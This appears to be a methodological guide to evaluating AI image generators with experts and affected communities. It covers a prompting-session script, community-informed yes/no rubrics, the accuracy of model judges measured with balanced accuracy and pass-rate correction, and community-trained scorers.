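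The most striking result was that the generators got 95% of Corinthian capitals right but only 5% of Doric and Ionic ones. Capitals are the carved blocks at the tops of columns. A Doric capital is plain, an Ionic one has scrolls and a Corinthian one is covered in leaves. Most of the Doric and Ionic capitals came out looking Corinthian. The models tended to add ornament, which suits a Corinthian capital but not a Doric one.

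Most forms already ask whether a picture matches its prompt, so a rater who knew what "Doric" meant could have caught this fault. Magrill and colleagues suggest simple checks for experts to make, such as whether the cushion of a Doric capital stays plain. They argue that automatic scores miss such rules, but they did not compute any for their images. The images date from January 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models.

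Their data also help a facilitator decide how many images to generate for each prompt. In 109 of the 150 sets of four, the images were either all accurate or all inaccurate. A facilitator who wants to find out whether a model can draw a Doric capital will therefore often learn more from a new prompt than from a fifth image from the same prompt.

*It looks sexy but it's wrong* (Ziman, Saharan and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 17 people who design or develop biomedical images. Their work depends on showing correctly how parts of the body fit together, at a level of detail that suits the audience. In the researchers' own experiments, image generators produced a beautifully shaded skull with holes missing or in the wrong places, and a polished drawing of a knee with tendons attached at the wrong points, both of which could still score well for looks.

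The interviewees ranged from enthusiastic users to people who avoided the tools, and those who used them did so at different stages of their work. It is therefore worth asking participants what stage an image is for, since a brainstorming sketch can contain errors that would be unacceptable in a leaflet for patients. The interviewees described their habits and opinions but did not write prompts in the interviews, so what they would have tested in a prompting session might differ from what they described.

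The artists raised another kind of concern. One asked for pictures of a café owner and complained that they looked like advertisements, with smiling, pretty faces, when real café owners are often tired. Such pictures match the prompt and may look completely realistic.

These studies support the view that experts in several fields have concerns of their own. But none of the studies also gave the same experts a standard form, so they can't show how many of those concerns a form would have missed.

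### A one-hour script

*PromptMap* (2025) describes 40-minute sessions with six users of image models, four of them professional artists. The participants spent 25 minutes on a task from their usual work and 15 minutes in an interview. An hour is enough time for both parts, plus some questions beforehand and a look at a larger set of images.

**0–5 minutes: welcome.** Explain that the session tests the model, not the participant, and that complaints are as useful as praise. Ask for permission to record, and repeat the warning about disturbing images.

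**5–12 minutes: the participant's work.** Ask these questions before showing any images:

1. "Tell me about the last time you needed a picture for your work. Who was it for?"
2. "What did it have to show?"
3. "What would have made a picture unusable for that job?"

**12–37 minutes: prompting.** Invite the participant to try the same job with the model, in their own words. Ask the first two of these questions while the image is generating and the rest once it appears:

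4. "What are you testing with this prompt?"
5. "What do you expect to see?"
6. "What do you see?"
7. "What did you expect that isn't there?"
8. "Could you use this? What would make this unusable?"
9. "What would you like to try next?"

There is no need to ask all six every time if the participant is already answering them aloud.

**Wider view (37–47 minutes).** Show a grid of 8 to 16 images from one of the participant's own prompts, generated in the background or by a colleague. For a slow model, use a prompt the participant sent in advance. Then show the list of what earlier participants tested.

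10. "What do you notice across these pictures that you didn't notice in a single one?"
11. "Other people have tested these things. Do any of them matter in your work?"

**47–57 minutes: looking back.**

12. "Which of today's problems matters most, and which could you live with?"
13. "What would make this model unusable for you?"
14. "What worked better than you expected?"
15. "What would you still want to test before relying on it?"

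Question 13 repeats question 3 in a broader form, so that researchers can compare what people wanted before and after seeing the images.

**57–60 minutes: close.** Ask whether the participant would answer a follow-up question and whether they know someone who would test different things.

For a group, have everyone answer questions 1 to 9 alone, in writing if necessary, and discuss the rest together.

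### What to record for each prompt

A recording of the screen and the conversation captures most of what matters, but a short record for each prompt makes the findings much easier to use. An architecture lecturer's invented session might produce this one:

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| The exact prompt and whose idea it was | "A Doric capital in morning light", the participant's |
| Model, version, settings and time | Model X, version 3, default settings, 10:42 |
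| Every image, as it appeared on screen | Four images, saved as screenshots |
| What the participant was testing | Whether the model can leave a plain form plain |
| What they expected, noted before the image appeared | A round cushion under a square slab |
| What they found, in their own words | "Somebody has put leaves on it." |
| What it means for the intended use | First-year students would learn the wrong style |
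| How sure they were, and who could check | Certain, a second historian will look |
| What they tried next | The same prompt with "no leaves" added |

The note about whose idea the prompt was separates concerns that participants raised themselves from those the facilitator suggested. The screenshots matter because a saved file may not match what the participant saw. In *Back to the Communities*, images downloaded from Gemini sometimes had different faces or clothes from the versions on screen. Gemini also produced suspiciously similar pictures when similar prompts followed each other closely. The researchers suspected that it was reusing earlier work but couldn't confirm this, which is a reason to record the order and times of the prompts.

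### Signs that a session is going wrong

**Participants test what the facilitator mentioned.** If the introduction gives missing contrast dye as an example and the next three radiologists all ask for contrast, their agreement is little evidence that contrast matters to them. The introduction should use an example from an unrelated field, and the first prompt should always be the participant's own.

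**The artists found the kinds of failure they were asked to look for.** De Groote and Riccio asked them to name something they expected a model to misrepresent, stereotype or censor, and then try to generate it. The researchers acknowledge that the sessions often revolved around bias as a result. The results show what such failures look like and how artists work around them, but not how often ordinary prompts produce them.

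A facilitator can guard against this by asking for at least one prompt that the participant expects to succeed, and by changing prompts one word at a time. One artist compared "two gay males kissing" with "two straight people kissing" and found that the model drew the men nude and the straight couple clothed. Without the second prompt, the artist might have assumed that the model usually drew kissing couples nude. The same artist was surprised that the model would show gay men kissing at all. Surprises like this are a good sign that participants are finding more than the session was designed to find.

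Polite, vague praise such as "That's impressive" may mean only that the participant is being kind to someone they assume built the model. A question about a real decision, such as "Would you put this in next week's lecture?" or "What would your strictest colleague say about it?", usually gets a more useful answer.

**Participants sometimes start trying to get a nice picture instead of testing the model.** Two people in the Vipera experiment were so dissatisfied with the first images that they kept rewriting their prompts to get better ones, and one became frustrated. Rewriting can reveal a lot about what a model responds to, but after three or four attempts it helps to ask the participant again what they are testing. If they no longer know, it is time to move on to a new subject.

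**Some complaints are about the software.** A few people in the same experiment criticised the labelling software when their task was to audit the image model. Remarks about slow buttons or confusing menus belong in a separate list.

**When participants blame themselves**, as R9 did after failing to find a pneumothorax in the radiology study, the fault may be the model's. The facilitator should neither agree with them nor tell them the model is wrong, since nobody knows yet. The facilitator can save the image, mark it for a second expert to check and ask the participant to describe what they were looking for.

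## Turning what experts say into criteria

Prompting sessions produce recordings, screenshots and remarks such as "Somebody has put leaves on it." To find out whether the next version of a model is better, a developer needs criteria that other people can apply to new images. A rubric is a written list of such criteria, each of which an image either meets or fails.

### Agreeing on the meaning first

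Social scientists face a similar problem when they measure democracy or media bias, which nobody can observe directly and which people define differently. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that AI developers should borrow their method. They adapt a framework that the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier published in 2001, in which measurement has three steps:

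- **Systematization** turns a vague idea into an explicit definition. For example, "a scan fit for teaching" might become a scan that shows the requested disease clearly and no other.
- **Operationalization** turns the definition into a procedure, such as instructions for human raters or for a model judge.
- **Application** uses the procedure on a chosen set of images to produce scores.

Wallach and colleagues add a fourth process, interrogation, which means checking at each step whether the scores still measure what people meant.

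The main example is text that demeans social groups. "Offensive" is too vague to measure, so the criteria are patterns that an annotator can count, such as comparing a group to animals or to a disease. Members of a group can then object to the list. For example, disabled people might point out that it doesn't include calling them "inspirational".

Experts can make such objections during systematization without knowing about classifiers or scoring rules. Once a procedure exists, outsiders have a much harder time seeing the choices behind it. For example, two widely used tests of stereotyping in language models relied on crowdworkers who had only a broad definition. The workers had to decide for themselves whether a true generalization about a group counts as a stereotype, and readers can't tell from the scores what they decided.

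The steps affect each other, and Wallach and colleagues expect researchers to revise a definition when it proves too costly or difficult to measure. An expert may also name something a picture can't show. For example, one rubric for a South Indian drum requires drumheads made of goat, cow or buffalo skin, which is hard to judge from a photograph.

### From workshop remarks to yes/no items

Wallach and colleagues do not explain how to involve people in systematization. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to do this with 27 people: ten blind or low-vision people in the UK, nine people from the Indian state of Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala.

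The researchers chose two objects for each group, with help from team members who belonged to it:

| Group | Objects |
|---|---|
| Blind and low-vision people in the UK | Guide cane, braille notetaker (an electronic device for reading and writing braille) |
| Tamil Nadu | Pallanguzhi (a board game), Mridangam (a drum) |
| Kerala | Kasavu saree (a white and gold garment), Chundan Vallam (a racing boat) |

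The online workshops lasted 45 to 90 minutes in the UK and two hours in India. Participants saw ready-made images, partly because live prompting might have produced offensive ones without warning. The UK set also included real photographs, since the researchers could find a photograph of a correct notetaker more easily than they could generate one.

Each workshop had two main tasks:

1. **Judging images.** The facilitator in the UK asked participants to imagine a media company that supplies pictures for slides. For each image, they said whether the company could show it or should never show it, and why. Indian participants could also answer "needs improvement".
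2. **Listing what matters.** Participants then named the most important features of a good picture of the object. In the UK, the facilitator also asked whether each feature could vary and which ones mattered most.

Blind participants listened to a description of each image and usually had a sighted friend or relative with them. The descriptions of canes always covered shape, material and colour, and each of the seven criteria in the finished cane rubric concerns one of these. Shape, material and colour are natural things to mention about a cane, but the descriptions may also have steered the discussion towards them.

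The researchers then separated the features that participants mentioned from the reasons they gave. For example, the feature participants objected to in one picture was a cane that looked like a walking stick. Their reason was that mainly sighted people use walking sticks, so the picture showed nothing distinctive about blind people's lives. The researchers turned the features into criteria and used the reasons as themes to group those criteria.

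Finally, the researchers dropped features that participants strongly disagreed about or considered less essential. This left 5 to 10 yes/no items for each object, 48 in all.

### The guide-cane rubric

Blind people hold a guide cane diagonally across the body to detect obstacles. The rubric has two themes and seven criteria. Johnson and colleagues applied it by hand to 50 new images, ten from each of five models:

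| Theme | Criterion | Images that met it |
|---|---|---|
| A blind person could use the cane | Not deformed | 82% |
| | No curved handle | 58% |
| | Shaped like a long stick, about 5 feet | 68% |
| | White sections on the body | 100% |
| | A tip at the bottom | 94% |
| Nobody would confuse it with an object that mainly sighted people use | Not a wooden walking stick | 100% |
| | No decorative stripes, as on a candy cane | 80% |
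| **Overall** | **All seven** | **40%** |

An image counts as appropriate only if it meets all seven criteria, so the share of appropriate images can't exceed 58%, the lowest figure in the table. If faults had occurred independently, only about 24% of images would have passed, so the faults must have clustered in the same images. One reason is that the models differed greatly. Nine of GPT Image-1's ten cane images passed, compared with none of Flux.1 Dev's. Both models are now old, so these figures are weak evidence about current ones.

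Under this rule, an image with one fault gets a 0, the same as an image with several. One image from the workshops showed a straight white cane with a red tip and a handle that curved downwards. Another showed a dark metal cane bent at a right angle. Going by their descriptions, the first fails only the criterion about handles, while the second is deformed and has no white sections.

An average would separate them, but the bent cane could still meet as many as five of the seven criteria, for instance by not being wooden or striped, although nobody could use it. When every criterion is essential, meeting some doesn't make up for failing others, so an all-or-nothing rule makes sense. A developer can keep that rule and also publish the result for each criterion. For the Mridangam drum, these results showed that GPT Image-1 mostly failed by adding decoration, while images from the other four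 models lacked the black circle in the middle of each drumhead.

### How well the rubrics matched people's judgments

Johnson and colleagues checked the rubrics against the workshop images, and for every object the rubric's label matched the participants' majority view on over 80% of images. But the researchers had built the rubrics from participants' comments on these same images, so the check shows only that little was lost in turning the comments into criteria. The person who applied each rubric had also run the workshops. Participants disagreed with each other on 33% of the images, so no set of labels could have matched everyone's view.

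The match is also less impressive than it sounds, because participants rejected most of the images. The reported rates imply these totals across all six objects:

| | Images out of 84 |
|---|---|
| Majority of participants accepted | 24 |
| Rubric accepted | 15 |
| Rubric and majority agreed | 71 (85%) |
| Agreement if a rubric rejected everything | 60 (71%) |

The rubric for the Mridangam rejected all 16 images, which matched the majority's judgment on 14 of them. The rubrics were stricter than the participants for five of the six objects, probably because of the all-or-nothing rule, since a person may forgive one small fault. The scoring may also have contributed, because the researchers counted "needs improvement" as acceptance.

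A better test would use new images and new participants, as Johnson and colleagues acknowledge. It should also include enough acceptable images to show whether the rubric can identify them.

### When a language model writes the rubric

A language model can write a rubric in seconds, so workshops need to add something that it would miss. Johnson and colleagues asked GPT-4o for criteria for each of the six objects, adapting a prompt from Szymanski and colleagues' study of dietitians and maths teachers. They then compared its rubrics with their own:

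| Object | GPT-4o's criterion | What the researchers learned from the community |
|---|---|---|
| Braille notetaker | Has a screen or other display for visual feedback | Blind users can't read a visual display, and many notetakers have none |
| Guide cane | Has a red band near the bottom | Red tape often signals that the user is deafblind |
| Mridangam | Says nothing about the black circles on the drumheads | Both circles must be there, because they affect the drum's tone |
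| Pallanguzhi | Has seven pits in each row | The number varies from five to seven |
| Kasavu saree | Is cotton or silk | It must be cotton |

The saree rubric was nearly right, but the notetaker rubric was the worst. A correct device would fail it for lacking a screen, while dots that don't form readable braille would pass as "rows of raised dots."

This comparison is limited because the researchers generated only one rubric for each object and judged it against their own understanding. They did not score the workshop images with GPT-4o's rubrics, so nobody knows how often the mistakes would have changed a verdict. GPT-4o is also an old model, and a current one may know more about notetakers.

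Even with better knowledge, there would still be reasons to ask people. Notetaking devices can have a standard or braille keyboard, and blind participants preferred pictures of the braille kind. They felt it better reflected a culture of touch and supported their campaigns for public investment in accessible technology. A model could predict this preference, but blind people would still have to say whether the prediction was right.

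It takes less work to have experts correct a rubric that a model has drafted. Johnson and colleagues suggest this as a first check, followed by proper workshops if the experts find serious mistakes. Experts may overlook what the draft leaves out, such as the black circles, so it is safer to ask for their own list before showing them the draft.

*AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) offers questions for reviewing a definition, including how stakeholders might misunderstand it and what concerns it might raise for disadvantaged groups. The reviewer then rates how well the definition suits its intended use and meets stakeholders' requirements.

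### Leaving out contested criteria

Participants disagreed about whether a picture of a cane with red reflective tape was appropriate, so the researchers left tape out of the rubric. Requiring tape would reject ordinary white canes, while forbidding it would reject correct pictures of canes that deafblind people use. Without a criterion for tape, the rubric accepts both. Everyone can also support the remaining criteria, so a low score clearly means that something is wrong with the picture.

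Leaving a disputed criterion out of the rubric has the same effect as siding with those who would accept every image. If only deafblind people object to a misleading red band on a cane, a rubric based on agreement will ignore this minority. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may reproduce dominant views. Small samples make this more likely, since only seven of the UK workshops discussed the cane and the objection might come from one person.

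How to treat a disagreement depends on its cause:

- **People have different cases in mind.** A conditional criterion may satisfy everyone, such as "if the prompt mentions a deafblind user, the cane has red bands". The boat rubric already works like this, since its criteria about rowers apply only if the picture shows any.
- **Someone may be mistaken about a fact.** A reference book or a second expert can settle it.
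- **People want different things.** Researchers can report results separately for each group, or bring people together to look for a compromise.

A published rubric should at least list the contested criteria and who disagreed about them. Otherwise, if red tape is missing from the rubric, a reader can't tell whether nobody mentioned it or the researchers removed it.

### What yes/no items lose

With yes/no items, a developer can see exactly what went wrong. "Four of ten drums lack the black circle" is more useful than an average of 3.1 out of 5. Yes/no items also suit automatic scoring, although some judgments may work better as an overall rating.

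But a yes/no item hides differences of degree. In the *MedSyn2* study, radiologists could also call a scan a partial match for a finding. One of them judged scans for ground-glass opacity, a hazy patch in the lung, and the result depends on how partial matches count:

| Scans | Match | Partial match | No match | "Yes" if partial counts | "Yes" if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 real | 9 | 5 | 1 | 14 | 9 |
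| 15 generated | 3 | 11 | 1 | 14 | 3 |

The generated scans do as well as the real ones under one definition of "yes", but much worse under the other. *MedSyn2* kept the three answers separate, so readers can see both results.

Yes/no items also make it hard to record a preference between two acceptable options. The finished notetaker rubric accepts either type of keyboard, so the score doesn't reflect the participants' preference for braille keyboards.

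Annotators still need judgment to answer yes/no questions. A second member of Johnson and colleagues' team, who had not engaged with the participants, applied the rubrics to the 50 new images of each object. The two annotators agreed on the final label for at least 92% of the images of four objects, but for only 64% of the cane images. Some disagreements came from loose wording. For example, the second annotator thought that "sections that are a white color" required at least two sections, when one was enough.

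Other disagreements came from knowledge that the rubric left out. One criterion was that the saree "must not contain heavy embellishments", and the annotators agreed on it for only 58% of images. One annotator had run the workshops and knew that participants accepted a decorated border but objected to extra decoration on the rest of the saree. The second annotator allowed no decoration at all. A few example images and a sentence of explanation would probably have prevented this.

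### An illustrative rubric for chest scans

The same steps work for the radiologists' concerns in *A Human-Centered Approach to Identifying Promises, Risks, & Challenges*. Suppose a lecturer wants a scan that shows students what a particular disease looks like. The rubric below is an example, and radiologists would need to correct it before anyone used it.

| Theme | Criterion | Where it comes from |
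|---|---|---|
| Students could learn to recognise the disease | 1. The requested disease is visible in the requested place | R4's missing pneumothorax |
| | 2. The scan is sharp enough to show the feature that identifies the disease | R7's uncertain dissection |
| | 3. If the prompt asks for contrast dye, the scan shows its effect | R3's pneumonia scan |
| | 4. If the prompt gives a size, the finding is within 20% of it | R5's 3-centimetre lesion |
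| Students would not learn anything false | 5. No other serious disease appears, unless it often accompanies the requested one | The cancer R3 had not asked for |
| | 6. Every structure is anatomically possible | R3's complaint about a space beside the lung that "doesn't connect to anything" |

The rubric leaves out words such as "small" and "mild" because radiologists use them inconsistently. A measurement avoids this problem, though the 20% figure is only a guess at what a lecturer would accept.

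Radiologists should decide which criteria are essential for each disease, because requiring every scan to meet all the criteria would work badly. R3's pneumonia scan fails the third criterion but could still have served as an example of the disease. For an aortic dissection, though, missing dye might make a scan useless.

In Chaudhry, Prasanna and Singh's (2026) framework, radiologists judge synthetic scans on anatomical fidelity, plausibility of the disease and overall image quality. The second, fifth and sixth criteria above are similar to these. The others measure how well the scan matches the prompt.

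### Which concerns need a test of the model

A rubric can show that a particular scan lacks contrast, but not that the model can't produce it. Other concerns are about students or courses, and no score for an image can settle them:

| Concern | What to test |
|---|---|
| Blurred scans, missing or invented findings | Each image, using the rubric |
| No contrast-enhanced scans | Many prompts that ask for contrast |
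| Poor control over size or severity | Pairs of prompts that differ in one detail |
| A disease appearing mostly in men | Many scans from prompts that don't mention sex |
| Students learning something false | How well students read real scans afterwards |
| Trainees seeing too many generated scans | The mix of real and generated scans in a course |
| A long wait | The time each scan takes |

*A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024) provides a template for stating such tests: measure the amount of a concept in instances from a population. For example, a test of contrast might take scans generated from prompts that radiology lecturers would write and measure the share that show contrast.

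The choice of population changes what the result means. R3 wrote prompts to find the model's limits, so a high failure rate on similar prompts would not show how often the model would fail for a lecturer. Wallach and colleagues recommend sampling from typical use to find out what users will encounter, and from deliberate attempts to cause failures when the aim is to fix them.

The number of prompts matters too, for the same reason as the number of participants. A model that succeeds one time in ten will fail five independent attempts in a row 59% of the time, but 30 in a row only 4% of the time. Checking the training data can help explain a run of failures, as it did for MedSyn.

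Testing whether the text controls a finding requires comparing scans. *One, No One and One Hundred Thousand CTs* describes a test using 396 reports of patients without fluid around the lungs. The researchers changed the relevant statement in each report to say there was fluid, then generated scans from both versions. They used the same seed, a number that fixes the random starting point, for both scans in a pair, so any difference came from the edit. They repeated this with three seeds and counted fluid as present if there was at least 5 millilitres.

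The score is the share of scans with fluid after the edit minus the share before it. For example, if fluid appears in 90% of scans after the edit and 85% before it, the score is 5 percentage points. A rubric applied only to the edited scans would pass 90% of them on this finding, even though the request had little effect.

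## Applying the criteria at scale and checking the scores

Experts can't score every image a developer wants to test. Suppose a developer generates four scans for each of 200 prompts, and a radiologist needs three minutes to apply a six-item rubric to one scan. Testing each version of the model would take 40 hours of the radiologist's time.

When there are too many images for experts to score, a developer can give the experts' rubric to a model judge or train a model to predict their scores. In both cases, experts still have to score some of the images so that the developer can check whether the model's scores are right.

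### Giving the rubric to a model judge

Johnson and colleagues tried the first approach with the rubrics from their workshops. They gave GPT-4o one image at a time, with all the criteria for that object and the themes behind them. The model scored each criterion 1 or 0, and gave an overall 1 only if the image met them all. Its scores varied between runs, so the researchers ran it five times on each image and averaged the results.

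They then compared its answers with those of the team member who had run the workshops. Both had judged the same 50 images of each object:

| Object | Accepted by the person | Accepted by GPT-4o | Agreement, all images | Agreement, images the person accepted | Agreement, images the person rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 44% | 84% | 84% | 83% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 20% | 82% | 65% | 83% |
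| Pallanguzhi (board game) | 18% | 12% | 78% | 22% | 90% |
| Mridangam (drum) | 10% | 21% | 84% | 76% | 85% |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 21% | 88% | 87% | 88% |
| Chundan Vallam (boat) | 0% | 17% | 83% | – | 83% |

GPT-4o was too lenient with five of the six objects. It accepted 17% of the boats, although the person had rejected every one. It was too strict with the board game and recognised only 22% of the acceptable boards.

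The team's second annotator agreed with the first more often than GPT-4o did on every object except the cane. For the cane, which had a loosely worded rubric, the second annotator agreed with the first 64% of the time, compared with 84% for GPT-4o.

### When rejecting everything scores better

The 82% agreement on braille notetakers is lower than a program would get by rejecting every picture. Only 4 of the 50 notetaker pictures were acceptable, so that program would agree with the person on the other 46, or 92%. For canes, it would agree on only 60%, well below GPT-4o's 84%.

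The program would still be useless, because it would never find a correct notetaker. A better measure should show this. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend one that gives equal weight to the acceptable and the unacceptable images, however many there are of each:

Balanced accuracy = (share of acceptable images accepted + share of unacceptable images rejected) / 2

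The program that rejects everything gets (0 + 1)/2, or 0.5, which is also what coin tosses would get on average. GPT-4o gets (0.65 + 0.83)/2 = 0.74 for notetakers and (0.84 + 0.83)/2, or about 0.84, for canes. Johnson and colleagues do not report balanced accuracy or the agreement from rejecting everything, but both follow from their figures:

| Object | Agreement from rejecting everything | GPT-4o's agreement | GPT-4o's balanced accuracy |
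|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 60% | 84% | 0.84 |
| Braille notetaker | 92% | 82% | 0.74 |
| Pallanguzhi | 82% | 78% | 0.56 |
| Mridangam | 90% | 84% | 0.81 |
| Kasavu saree | 88% | 88% | 0.88 |
| Chundan Vallam | 100% | 83% | Can't be calculated |

GPT-4o's agreement is only a few points lower on the board game than on the notetaker, but its balanced accuracy on the board game is close to chance. Balanced accuracy is undefined for the boat because there were no acceptable images.

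The choice of measure can change which judge a developer picks. In one of Collot and colleagues' examples, about 8% of 1,000 answers from a language model broke a safety rule. One judge caught 76% of these violations and cleared 85% of the other answers, while a second caught 57% and cleared 92%. The second judge had higher plain accuracy (90% against 85%) because most answers were harmless, but the first had higher balanced accuracy (0.81 against 0.75), which is the average of the two rates.

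Even when a judge has good balanced accuracy, most of the images it accepts may be unsuitable for a charity to publish. On an average run, GPT-4o accepted about ten images of notetakers, of which fewer than three were acceptable.

### Which criteria the judge got wrong

Agreement also varied widely between criteria, which the overall verdict does not show. GPT-4o and the person agreed on more than 80% of images for 44% of the 48 criteria in the six rubrics, and on less than 50% of images for 10% of them.

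GPT-4o did well on features that are easy to see, such as whether a cane has white sections (98% agreement). It did worst on shape and arrangement, with 39% agreement on whether the dots formed valid braille cells and 43% on the shape of the boat's stern. It also did badly on materials that are hard to identify from a picture, such as the skin of a drumhead (46%).

Newer judges seem to have similar trouble with arrangement. *UniGenBench++* (2025) sorted 168 disagreements between people and a Gemini judge by cause. Composition and the relations between objects accounted for 53% of them, and borderline visual evidence for another 21%.

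High agreement on a criterion can be misleading for the same reason as high overall agreement. If most images meet a criterion, a judge that always answers "yes" will usually be right. These four criteria all had agreement above 80%:

| Criterion | Agreement | Faulty images that GPT-4o caught |
|---|---|---|
| The cane is not deformed | 84% | 11% |
| The saree is off-white with a woven gold border | 84% | 3% |
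| The board's pits are circular and evenly spaced | 83% | 0% |
| The boat's paddles are long and angled down to the water | 88% | 0% |

GPT-4o missed many faults but still rejected most bad images, because a bad image often has several faults and the judge needs to catch only one. Its verdicts were therefore more reliable than its reasons, which is a problem for a developer who wants to know what to fix. According to GPT-4o, 88% of the drum images had the leather straps that run along the body, but the person found them in only 32%. A developer who relied on the judge would have concluded that the straps needed little work.

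### Are newer judges good enough?

GPT-4o is an old model, and Johnson and colleagues did not try to get its best performance. Recent results are often better, but they vary widely with the task and with how researchers ask the questions.

For *GenOlympiad* (2026), 41 people answered 365 questions about generated images, and the automatic procedure reached the same pass or fail result as the majority on 95.3% of them. But on 117 questions that depend on finding evidence in the picture, the judge matched people's answers only 68.4% of the time when the researchers asked it the question without first making it locate the evidence.

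*Modality Maturity Index* (2026) had people and a model judge each mark whether outputs were correct. They agreed on 66.5% of the 415 image judgments. Both marked roughly half of all outputs correct, so they would have agreed on about half by chance. Corrected for chance, their agreement on images was only 0.28, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

None of these tests used a rubric from radiologists, and none shows that a general-purpose judge can find a small nodule in a stack of CT images. For some medical criteria, ordinary measuring software may work better. The researchers who tested edits to chest scans, for example, measured the volume of fluid, which doesn't require a language model.

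### Correcting the pass rate

A judge with known error rates can still be useful, because a developer can correct for them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect tests. It uses the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of acceptable images that it accepts, and its specificity, which is the share of unacceptable images that it rejects:

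True pass rate = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For braille notetakers, GPT-4o had a sensitivity of 0.65 and a specificity of 0.83. Suppose it now judges pictures from two other models, and accepts 20% of the first model's notetakers and 45% of the second's:

- First model: (0.20 + 0.83 − 1) / (0.65 + 0.83 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.48, or about 6%
- Second model: (0.45 + 0.83 − 1) / (0.65 + 0.83 − 1) = 0.28 / 0.48, or about 58%

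The judge overrated the weak model and underrated the strong one, which shrank the gap between them from 52 percentage points to 25. Collot and colleagues show that the measured gap always equals the true gap multiplied by the formula's denominator, here 0.48, which statisticians call Youden's J. A judge with a low J can easily hide a real improvement.

The correction is only as accurate as the error rates it uses. GPT-4o's sensitivity for notetakers comes from just four acceptable images. If it had recognised one more of them, its sensitivity would have been 0.90 and the estimate for the second model would fall from 58% to 38%. If it had recognised one fewer, the formula would give 122%, which is impossible.

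Lee and colleagues calculate how many human labels a developer needs. In one of their examples, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 and accepts 30% of a very large set. About 200 labelled examples, half of them acceptable, would narrow the 95% confidence interval for the true rate to 10 percentage points.

The formula also assumes that the judge has the same error rates for every model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this on exam answers by two language models. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.38 for the first model's answers and 0.09 for the second's, which is barely better than guessing. In one case, correcting both models' scores with the judge's error rates on one model's answers made the more accurate model look clearly worse.

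The same could happen with images. GPT Image-1's main fault was adding too much decoration to drums, and GPT-4o caught only 18% of the drums with this fault. The other image models' drums tended to have several faults, including some that GPT-4o usually caught, such as looking like a different instrument. GPT-4o may therefore have overrated GPT Image-1 relative to the other models. Estimating a judge's error rates separately for each image model is safer.

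### Training a scorer on a community's ratings

A rubric requires people to put their criteria into words. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers*, published in November 2026, avoids this by training a model on examples. It covers three disability organisations: one for blind and low-vision people in Kenya, one for people of short stature in Kenya and one for little people in the United States.

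Each organisation first built a Community Library of 400 real photographs that show its members as they want to be seen. A designated lead organised the work and consulted other members. The Kenyan organisation for blind people began with a workshop for 16 people with visual impairments, then visited schools in towns and rural areas. More than 50 members helped make or review the photographs over three months.

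The photographs are sorted by theme, such as education or employment, and each has a detailed description. One describes a blind shop owner arranging products on shelves with a sighted assistant.

The researchers then made a set of generated images for the lead to rate:

1. They picked 100 descriptions at random, spread evenly across the themes.
2. They gave each description to three image models of differing quality, which produced 300 images.
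3. They removed the most offensive images.
4. The lead rated each remaining image from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good) for how well it represented the community.

The leads gave one overall score because they had found other kinds of rating difficult in early trials. They struggled to say whether a picture that made a disabled person look childish was better or worse than one that left out the disability, and they could not consistently judge representation separately from image quality.

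An overall score also lets a lead rate a picture highly despite a fault. The lead for blind people in Kenya would give a high rating to a respectful picture of a learner using a braille device in an inclusive classroom, even if the device was imperfect. Under the notetaker rubric from the UK workshops, the same picture would fail if the braille was invalid.

Finally, the researchers trained a separate copy of Phi-4-Multimodal, a fairly small model that reads images and text, on each lead's ratings. Each trained copy, called a Community Scorer, takes an image and its prompt and returns a number from 1 to 5. Training took less than three and a half hours per community on a single graphics processor.

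### How closely the scorers matched the leads

To test the scorers, the researchers wrote 40 new prompts for each community, such as "A blind person cooking", and generated new images. The same leads each rated 90 to 120 images. The prompts covered similar subjects to the earlier ones, so the test did not measure how the scorers handle unfamiliar subjects.

The main measure was Kendall's tau, which compares how two raters order the same images. It takes every possible pair of images and checks whether both raters prefer the same one:

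Kendall's tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A tau of 1 means identical orders, 0 means no relation and −1 means opposite orders. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.50 means the two raters put 75% of pairs in the same order. Ratings from 1 to 5 produce many ties, which some versions of the formula adjust for.

The researchers compared the Community Scorers with several automatic scores. CLIPScore, HPSv2 and VQ2 measure how well an image matches the prompt or how appealing it is in general. CAIRE retrieves outside information to score an image's cultural relevance, and LLaVAScore uses a model's rating of how well the image and text match. The researchers also compared the Community Scorers with Phi-4 as it was before any training on the leads' ratings.

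| Score | Blind people, Kenya | People of short stature, Kenya | Little people, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| HPSv2 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| VQ2 | 0.00 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| CAIRE | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| LLaVAScore | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Phi-4 without training | −0.05 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| **Community Scorer** | **0.22** | **0.35** | **0.50** |

Most of the standard scores were close to useless for this purpose. The Community Scorers had the highest tau in all three communities and beat untrained Phi-4 by a statistically significant margin in each. But their lead over LLaVAScore, the best ready-made alternative, was not significant in any community after the researchers corrected for making three comparisons. The evidence that training helps is therefore stronger than the evidence that these scorers beat LLaVAScore.

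The untrained Phi-4 was also a weak baseline. It has 4.6 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models, and received only a short description of the community. A much stronger model might do better without training, especially if it could see photographs from the library. *PixelBench* (2026) used GPT-6 Astra to score pixel art and got an average tau of 0.53 with human rankings, or 0.56 when the judge also saw a reference image. Pixel art is a different task, so these figures aren't directly comparable to the scorers' results, but they show that a current judge can rank images moderately well without training on local ratings.

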